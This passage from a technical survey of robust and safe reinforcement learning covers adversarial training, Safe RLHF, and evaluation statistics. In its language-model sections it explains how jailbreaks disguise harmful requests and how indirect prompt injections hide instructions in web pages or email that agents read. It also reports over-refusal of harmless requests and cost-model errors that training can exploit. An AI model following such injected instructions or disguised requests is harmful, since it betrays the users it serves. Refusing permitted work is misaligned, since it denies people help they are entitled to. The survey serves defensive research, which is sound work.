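2. Choose the agent's policy with the best worst-case score, using the most favourable predictions consistent with the data. This encourages exploration.
3. Choose the adversary that does this policy the most harm, using the least favourable predictions.
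4. Run both policies in the real environment and add the results to the data.

Ganguly and colleagues proved that the average shortfall in performance and the average violation both shrink towards zero as training continues. Safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones in the average violation. The proof assumes that the dynamics, policies, rewards and costs all change smoothly, that the noise is independent from step to step, and that the model's error estimates are correct. It also requires that the uncertainty shrink fast enough as data accumulate and that the learner can control the adversary during training, which is easy in a simulator but not on a public road.

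The guarantee is weak for long tasks because the bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the episode length and $C$ is greater than 1 and depends on how abruptly the system can change. If $C$ were 2, an episode of 500 steps would multiply the bound by more than $10^{150}$. The violation bound also covers only the adversary the algorithm chose in each episode, so another adversary might push the same policy further over budget.

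The experiments compared RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, an earlier unconstrained algorithm from *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). On a pole-balancing task, both earned nearly the maximum reward of 500. RHC-UCRL kept its cost below the limit of 30, while RH-UCRL persistently exceeded it after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, RH-UCRL earned more reward but stayed over the limit. These tests show that the penalty works, but not that it works better than the alternatives, because they included no other safety-constrained method.

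### Separate policies for safety and reward

The method that Li and colleagues published in 2023, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), uses two adversaries, one that attacks safety and one that attacks reward. It also replaces the average budget with a limit that must hold at every step. If $g(s)$ is the present safety margin, the best margin the agent can guarantee is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\; \max_a \min_{\bar{a}} V(s')\right\}$$

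where $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's action. This is the reachability equation for safety filters with an adversary added. The states where $V$ is zero or more form the robust invariant set, in which the agent can stay safe whatever the adversary does.

The adversary makes this set smaller. The robot travelling at 3 metres per second could stop in 2.25 metres, but if an adversary can weaken its braking from 2 metres per second squared to 1.5, it needs 3 metres. If the robot is 2.5 metres from a wall, it is therefore safe without the adversary but outside the robust invariant set.

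DRAC trains a safety policy to keep the margin as large as possible, which also identifies the set. Inside the set, a task policy maximises worst-case return using only actions that keep the agent there. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy, since pursuing reward makes little sense when the adversary can force a violation. Li and colleagues proved that both policies converge to the best possible ones when states and actions are finite and each combination of actions in a given state always has the same result. The deep-learning version uses neural networks for both policies, both adversaries and the multiplier, so the proof doesn't cover it.

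In tests on balancing a pole, driving a car along a track and walking on two legs, with five random seeds, DRAC stayed safe without an adversary and under both kinds of attack. It also got more reward than the two methods trained for safety alone, even when there were no disturbances. A version without the reward adversary got considerably less reward but was just as safe, even under reward attacks it hadn't been trained on. Its safety fits the theory, because the robust invariant set should protect against any disturbance within the assumed limits, whatever its purpose.

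Li and colleagues attacked the policies with the adversaries that DRAC had trained against, which gave DRAC an advantage over the other methods. They did not train new adversaries against the finished policies. The KataGo defences also looked strong until Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers.

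## Applying both ideas to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the MDP for this process, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the conversation. Many methods treat a whole reply as a single action, because the reward comes only at the end. If the model works as an agent, the next state also includes whatever comes back from a web page, an email or another program.

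Nothing in a conversation keeps score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a score from people's preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model $R$, learns to give the better one a higher score. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, it assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

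If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, people would prefer it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write replies with high scores. A penalty on KL divergence usually keeps the model close to the original.

### A budget for harmful replies

A detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful, so giving it a single score means trading one against the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to judge the two separately. The workers first labelled each reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

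The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$. Because of the labels, the sign of the cost has a meaning: it should be positive for a harmful reply and negative for a safe one. Ideally, no reply would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

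Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier, updated during training, sets how heavily cost is penalized.

A limit on this average is more lenient than a robot's cost budget. A robot's safe trip adds nothing to its total cost, but a very safe reply has a negative cost and can cancel out a harmful one. Nine refusals that score −2 each and one dangerous answer that scores 10 average −0.8, which meets the limit if $d$ is 0.5.

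Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to its training data. On a test set with many dangerous prompts, people judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which corresponds to the final model winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, but in comparisons by GPT-4, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did. All these tests used single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

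### When the estimate of harm is wrong

The multiplier depends on the cost model's scores, which only estimate harm. In the first round, the sign of the score correctly classified 95.6% of test replies as safe or harmful. In the next two rounds, accuracy was about 85%.

Training can amplify these errors. Suppose a cost model wrongly passes 50 of every 1,000 harmful replies, and those 50 also earn high rewards. Reinforcement learning will make such replies more common, because they score as both helpful and safe. An operator who watched only the learned cost would not notice the increase. The 2.45% figure avoids this problem because people judged the replies.

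Most later work has improved the constraint or the way training meets it:

- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) penalises only costs above zero, so very safe replies can't make up for harmful ones.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a model that meets the limit with a chosen probability, a guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks.
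- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.
- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but makes its updates anticipate the next gradient, which reduces the swings.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates text.

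*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the chance of harm instead of the average harm. On three fine-tuning tasks, its method's task performance differed from that of a simpler multiplier method by no more than 0.02. The new method caused less harm on two tasks and about the same on the third, but it took more computation because it calculates the constraint's gradient separately.

A better constraint does not correct a faulty cost model. A method may guarantee with 95% confidence that the average learned cost is within the limit, but if the cost model gives a low score to a new kind of dangerous answer, the language model can produce that answer without violating the guarantee.

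### One model attacks and another defends

For a chat model, the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model should refuse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one network to play both attacker and defender. Each round has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a simple request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise.
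2. It rewrites the request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, and loses some if its rewriting turned a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse.

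For a simplified version of this game, Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its payoff at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the payoff below zero. The result assumes that the judge is right and that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, so the training includes harmless requests.

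The table shows results before and after this training. WildJailbreak contains requests written inside elaborate prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | WildJailbreak: harmful requests that succeeded | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | XSTest: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
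| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

Attacks succeeded much less often, but the models refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. For the standard Llama model, these refusals rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. This problem was far worse with another defence, LLM-LAT, which removed nearly all harmful replies from the same model but cut the share of XSTest questions the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

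Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished Qwen models with methods that revise their prompts based on the model's replies. One of these, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases, down from 76% to 88%. The safety gains held up under other judges, so the models had not simply learned to exploit the errors of the judge used in training.

An attacker can also learn too narrow a set of attacks. When the defender was fixed, 86% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, but no tactic made up more than 30% when both sides learned. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that joint training with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, tends to make attacks less diverse, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate networks for attacker and defender and trains them in turn, as RARL does. It also mixes harmful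 and harmless requests in equal proportion.

### Hardening agents against prompt injection

An agent that reads email or browses the web faces another kind of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read, so that it follows them instead of the user's request. (In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions from the system's developer.)

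OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work against the company's browser agent. The attacker could first try each idea in a simulator that returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

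In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger attacker at OpenAI, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent production models. The attacker may alter only one tool's output or a limited set of files, and automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they don't benefit from refusing to do anything. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders taught it to look for each one's weaknesses.

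OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but held out the strongest half of them for testing. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains from the same approach. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make its browser agents resist prompt injections, and The Decoder reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table combines these results. Gray Swan is an outside security company.

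| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injections | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
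| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Resistance has improved quickly, but measured resistance depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 failed against one direct injection in 2,000 and against a large share of the attacks chosen for their difficulty. The tests also differ in their safeguards and possibly in their attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. Even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

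The number of attempts matters too. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, single attacks on a Claude model from early 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it was operating a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk for an earlier browser agent.

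These gains did not come from refusing more. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and found its normal capabilities unaffected. It also found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests.

Smaller models have also learned defences that carry over to new attacks, though less completely. In *ToolHazard* (2026), training an eight-billion-parameter model on three types of injection cut the success rate of three other types from 37.19% to 26.92%. *CoER* (2026) trains attackers and tool-using agents against each other, and *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against adaptive injections inside a learned simulation of the web.

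### What makes text harder than robotics

Engineers can limit how far an attacker may shift a robot's sensor reading, but there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to text. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" reverses an instruction's meaning and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing it. GPT-Red's rules therefore limit where the attacker may write, and only sometimes how much. Without a limit on the size of a change, the certificates used for sensor readings have no obvious equivalent for text. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

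A simulator can also detect when a robot has fallen, but none can predict whether an answer will help somebody cause harm, because that depends on what the person already knows and does next. Training therefore has to rely on a judge's opinion. Prompt injection is easier to judge, because a program can check whether an agent sent a private file to the wrong address. *IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI study of conflicting instructions, warns that without rewards a program can check, the attacker's and defender's goals may drift away from real robustness. It suggests that such rewards may be essential as this kind of training grows.

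The set of possible attacks is also open-ended. New attackers beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried in Go, where a player has at most a few hundred legal moves. A browser agent may encounter hostile instructions in any email, document or web page, a range that OpenAI calls "effectively unbounded". Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections.

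For these reasons, OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and it recommends limiting what an agent can do as well as training it. For example, users can keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, such as a bank account, so that it can't send money from them even if an injection succeeds.

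## Measuring robustness and safety

For robust methods, researchers usually report a policy's return in the nominal environment, then under a few attacks or with changed settings such as friction and mass. For constrained methods, they report average return and average cost, and they call a policy safe if its average cost is within budget. Anyone deploying the policy also needs to know how it would perform under untested attacks and in new episodes.

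### Upper and lower bounds on the worst case

Testing a policy against attacks gives an upper bound on its worst-case expected return, because the threat model may allow a more harmful attack than any tested. If a policy's average return falls from 6,000 to 2,000 under the strongest attack tested, its worst-case return is at most 2,000, aside from sampling error. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted attack can push the expected return below a certain value. If that value is 500, the worst-case return is between 500 and 2,000. Without a certificate, there is only the upper bound, which can be far too high if the tested attacks were weak.

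Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show how far off a measurement of robustness can be. They tested defences against false observations with three families of trained attackers. Robust SARSA learns to estimate the value of the agent's actions and looks for false readings that lead the agent to choose bad actions. SA-RL learns to produce the false reading directly. PA-AD learns which action would do the most harm, then computes a false reading that makes the agent take it. The table shows returns on Walker2d, with the lowest result from each family of attackers.

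| Training | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| WocaR-RL (estimates worst-case value) | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| PA-ATLA (trains against a PA-AD attacker) | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis (the paper's own method) | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would have put PA-ATLA's worst-case return at 4,701, more than twice the figure for Advis. Robust SARSA lowers PA-ATLA's return to 1,624, below Advis's minimum of 2,155. Both minimums have standard deviations above 1,000, so even this order is uncertain. Advis's minimum is also only an upper bound on its worst-case return.

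### Robust-Gymnasium

Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues' collection of more than sixty tasks, lets researchers test agents against many kinds of disturbance with the same software. The tasks include two-legged walking, mazes, robotic hands, kitchen chores, teams of robots and walking under safety constraints. A user picks a task, then chooses to disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change to the robot's body or dynamics, or a change to its surroundings, such as a second arm that gets in the way. It can act at every step or only now and then, and during training or only afterwards.

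Gu and colleagues ran standard, robust, safe and multi-agent methods on a sample of these tasks:

| Methods | Task | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: PPO and SAC | HalfCheetah | Gaussian noise on observations or actions | Return fell as the noise grew, especially for PPO trained without it |
| Robust: OMPO | Ant and Hopper | Changing gravity and wind, or body shape | Return fell significantly |
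| Robust: RSC, ATLA and DBC | Opening a door, lifting an object | Linked changes, such as the door's distance and handle height | RSC held up better than the other two |
| Safe: CRPO and PCRPO | Walker2d | Gaussian noise on actions or on the observed cost | CRPO soon got worse, while PCRPO did better with noise than without |
| Multi-agent: MAPPO and IPPO | HalfCheetah with two agents | Disturbed observations, actions or rewards | Both got worse |
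| Standard: PPO | Ant | False observations chosen by a language model | Return fell more than under uniform noise |

Only the last row involves an adversary. Some of the paper's captions call Gaussian noise an "adversary attack", but the noise isn't chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses. The language model is a weak adversary because it is told to alter the agent's readings slightly when the reward has risen, but isn't trained to find alterations that work better. These tests are good evidence that several methods are fragile, but much weaker evidence that the methods that did well, such as PCRPO, are robust, because a trained attacker might still defeat them.

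### Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has become the most widely used benchmark for constrained control tasks. Its simulated robots drive to goals past hazards, push objects or run under a speed limit.

Cost alone can be a misleading measure of safety. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from this benchmark over 10,000 episodes per setting, counting an episode as a failure if the agent didn't complete its task or if its cost exceeded 100. Without noise, a car trained with PPO always completed its task but exceeded the cost limit in 19.5% of episodes. With a little noise on its sensors, it exceeded the limit in 14.6% of episodes but failed the task in 70%, and its combined failure rate rose from 19.5% to 74.5%.

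Safety-Gymnasium runs mainly on ordinary processors, which makes large comparisons slow. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a similar benchmark that runs entirely on a graphics processor. They estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In Spider Lift, for example, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the ground, depending on the level.

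Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe RL methods with plain PPO, which ignores cost. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and evaluated the final policies over 128 episodes. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25, and it won the task if it had the highest reward among the methods that were safe on that task. Each cell shows the number of wins, then the share of the eight tasks on which the method was safe.

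| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 / 25% | 1 / 12% | 0 / 0% | 2 / 12% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 0 / 88% | 0 / 38% | 1 / 25% | 1 / 50% |
| PPO with multiplier | 2 / 88% | 0 / 100% | 0 / 100% | 2 / 96% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 0 / 100% | 0 / 50% | 1 / 88% | 1 / 79% |
| Saute RL with PPO | 1 / 38% | 0 / 25% | 0 / 12% | 1 / 25% |
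| P3O (raises a penalty while over budget) | 2 / 62% | 3 / 75% | 3 / 75% | 8 / 71% |
| FOCOPS (limits the size of policy updates) | 1 / 75% | 2 / 88% | 3 / 88% | 6 / 83% |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 1 / 75% | 2 / 62% | 0 / 38% | 3 / 58% |

No method dominates. P3O won most often but went over budget in 7 of the 24 combinations of task and level. PPO with a multiplier went over in only one, but it usually earned less reward. PPO's two wins came on tasks where a policy that ignored cost stayed within budget, so the limit had no effect.

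These counts don't reflect the size of the rewards or costs. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1, while plain PPO earned 15.6, so none of the safe methods had really learned the task. PPO with a PID multiplier failed on four Level 2 tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and each of those failures counts the same as plain PPO's cost of 1,245 on another task.

All these agents received exact measurements of their own bodies and, where needed, of nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four, including plain PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with measurements, and less still with a camera that watched from outside. The methods also had more trouble keeping costs within budget.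 For a real robot that relies on a camera, these tests are more realistic than the ones in the table.

### Gaps between training and evaluation

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested safe methods on nine kinds of planning problem, such as running power plants, managing stock and blending chemicals. Optimisation software can solve the deterministic versions exactly, so the researchers could compare each policy with the best possible one. In a power-generation task, TRPO with a multiplier had operating costs 11% above the optimum and a safety cost of 9.2, within the budget of 25.

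They also compared each policy's average at the end of training with its average over ten evaluation episodes. They counted a gap as significant if it exceeded both 100 and 30%, or just 100 when the training result was close to zero. On a task of scheduling machine maintenance, P3O and FOCOPS had significant gaps in cost, with evaluation costs of 752 and 616. Evaluation cost can also be lower than training cost. SAC with a multiplier had a significant gap on a battery-storage task, where its evaluation cost was 0.03, so its training cost must have been above 100.

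Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that methods such as SAC have gaps because they learn from data collected by earlier versions of the policy. They also argue that gaps in methods like FOCOPS mostly reflect caution about reward, not broken constraints. The second explanation doesn't fit the maintenance task, where the FOCOPS policy's cost was about 25 times the budget.

Switching off a policy's randomness during testing is another possible cause. Suppose training leaves the building-site robot taking the short route on 51% of trips. If testers always make it take its more probable action, it takes the short route every time, and its fall rate roughly doubles. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) switched off randomness when they evaluated their driving policies in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a reasonable choice if the deployed policy will also be deterministic.

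The way researchers combine reward and cost also affects which methods rank highest. Ramanujam and colleagues rescaled both to a 0–1 range on each task and ranked methods by weighted differences between the two. On the maintenance task, two versions of SAC came out best because of their high reward, although each had a cost of 11,461 and would have failed a strict limit of 25.

### How many episodes are enough

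Suppose the owner of the building-site robot wants evidence that it falls on fewer than one trip in 200. If the true fall rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trips in a row without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.005$, this drops below 5% when $n$ reaches 598. After 598 trips without a fall, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. In general, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, $n$ episodes without a failure give an upper limit of

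$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (as in SafeOR-Gym's evaluations) | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 (as in CRAX's evaluations) | 2.3% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 (as in CORE-RL's evaluations) | 0.03% |

Pooling the episodes from CRAX's ten training runs would give 1,280 episodes and lower the limit to 0.23%, but this limit would apply to the average failure rate of ten different policies. One policy could still fail in 2.3% of episodes if the other nine never failed.

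When some episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper limit. For $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, it finds the rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

An owner who decides in advance to allow one fall needs 947 trips instead of 598. The longer test is less likely to reject a good robot. A robot that falls on one trip in 1,000 has a 45% chance of failing the 598-trip test, but a 24% chance of failing the 947-trip test.

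The robot that meets its budget by tossing a coin has a fall rate of exactly 0.5%, the most its budget allows. At 95% confidence, a test can show that the rate is lower at most 5% of the time, however many trips it includes. Reinforcement learning with a cost budget tends to produce such policies, because the best policy often uses the whole budget. An owner who wants evidence that the robot meets a limit should train it with a stricter one. GS and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They required the upper confidence limit on the failure rate to be at most 5%, and their best car policy failed in 4.6% of episodes. Even with 10,000 episodes, its upper confidence limit was 5.1%, so they rejected it.

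An average cost is harder to pin down than a failure rate because a rare episode can be very expensive. If costs lie between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the true average is above the measured one by at most

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, a sample of 128 episodes gives a margin of error of 108 at 95% confidence, which is too wide to check a budget of 25. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 episodes. Researchers can use tighter formulas when costs vary little, but those depend on the sample including the high-cost episodes. GS and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality to return and got an equally loose bound. A policy with an average return of 26 had a guaranteed average of only −274, which implies that they allowed for returns spanning a range of about 20,000.

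All these calculations assume independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset their simulator and drew new starting positions and noise each time. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may share a set-up or an operator, or run back to back. If the robot makes all 598 trips on one dry afternoon, they provide evidence only about similar conditions. Estimating the fall rate from another policy's records (off-policy evaluation) would require fewer trips but introduce other errors.

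### When an opponent chooses the episodes

A failure rate describes episodes drawn the same way as the test episodes. If a robot always falls from one starting spot out of 10,000 and never from the others, it has a 94% chance of completing 598 trips from random spots without a fall, but an opponent who can choose the spot can make it fall every time.

Running more random trips doesn't solve this, because even if a test of 100,000 trips reveals a few falls, the upper limit on the fall rate will be tiny and still won't apply to the opponent. The owner could instead run 598 trips against a particular attacker. That would put an upper limit on the failure rate against that attacker, but a different one might succeed more often, as the Go programs' developers found.

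### What to check in a published result

Attackers reused from training, or tuned against some other defence, are a poor test of a finished policy. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 settings against each of six defences and picked the strongest 5% for each. These lists had little in common, so settings that worked well against one defence were often weak against another. The researchers also found that average return under attack can rank the wrong policy first. In a comparison of five agents, the mean and the median both ranked an agent that collapsed under some attacks above one that never did. The lowest return is a better guide when one failure would be unacceptable, while the average over the worst few percent of attackers suits less critical uses.

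The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest level of every task and measured how the 95% confidence interval shrank as they added runs. On average, it was ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, and their interval was narrower than the one from all twenty, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence. In their driving experiments, Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of policies with the same settings, and the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the sets. That difference is more than half of their method's main improvement on the same measure, which was 12 points.

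Tuning can reverse the ranking of methods. On CRAX's block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned a reward of about 50 in a test of different settings, while P3O and the two multiplier methods earned 25 to 34. Lowering one PPO setting, which limits how much each update changes the policy, raised the other three to about 81 and barely changed their costs. When researchers tune their own method carefully and leave the others at default settings, any advantage they find may come from the tuning.

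Final results also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far a method's cost exceeded its budget, averaged over all of training and expressed as a fraction of the budget. With a budget of 25, a method with a cost of 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second would score 0.5, even though it ended within budget. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the highest average excess on most tasks. On the task where a humanoid runs under a speed limit, its average excess was more than the budget itself, yet its final policy was safe.

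Finally, an evaluation should measure how much the protection reduces ordinary return. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark that pairs attacks with defences, found that some common defences significantly reduce performance when there is no attack. On Walker2d without an attack, Advis's return was about a quarter lower than the smoothness penalty's. For safe methods, an evaluation should check whether the agent still does its task. In the hardest of Tetteh and Fleming's traffic settings, their method reduced the share of very high-cost episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But in 28.6% of its episodes, the car incurred no cost and earned almost no return, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. On a separate racing track, none of their policies completed even the first stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven less far.

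## Training policies that are easy to assess

An owner who can't run 598 test trips for every new policy can instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's performance from records of an older one. Alternatively, the owner can train the policy so that a short test predicts its performance well.

### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

Suppose an older policy sent the building-site robot down the short route on 10% of trips. The owner has records of 100 trips and wants to know what the robot would earn if it always took the short route. The true answer is 9.

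Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes to represent the new policy. Each episode's return is multiplied by

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The estimate is the average of these weighted returns. On the building site there is only one decision, so a short trip has a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and a long trip has a weight of 0. If the records contain ten short trips and no falls, the estimate is 10. If one of the ten ended in a fall, the estimate is 0. Fourteen short trips without a fall would give 14, which is more than any trip can earn. The method is right on average, but its standard error here is about 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for 100 trips by the new policy itself.

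In longer tasks the weights multiply. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and the old one picks the same action 90% of the time. Then only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 matches the new policy throughout. That episode has a weight of about 38,000, and all the others have a weight of zero. Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the actions taken up to that step. Still, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found such estimates unreliable on simulated robots. They either vanished or varied enormously, even though 90% of the recorded actions came from the policy under evaluation.

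Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning the new policy's value function from the records:

1. Start with any guess for $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the new policy.
2. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, compute the target $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the new policy would take in $s'$.
3. Fit a network to these targets, and repeat step 2 with the updated network until its values settle.
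4. Average the network's values over the starting states.

These estimates vary less, but they can be biased. If the old policy never took the short route, the network has to estimate that route's value from trips on the long one, and more records of those trips won't correct the estimate. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that the method is also prone to overestimating values.

A doubly robust estimator starts with a learned value and uses importance sampling to correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. For a single decision and $n$ records, the estimate is

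$$\hat{V} = \hat{Q}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left(G_i - \hat{Q}(a_i)\right)$$

where $G_i$ is the recorded return, $\hat{Q}(a_i)$ is the learned value of the recorded action, and $\hat{Q}(\pi)$ is the learned value of the action the new policy would take. Suppose the learned value of the short route is 9.5. Fourteen short trips without a fall now give an estimate of 10.2 instead of 14. But if there are ten short trips and one ends in a fall, the estimate is still 0. The correction removes the noise from how often the old policy happened to pick each route, and leaves the noise from rare falls.

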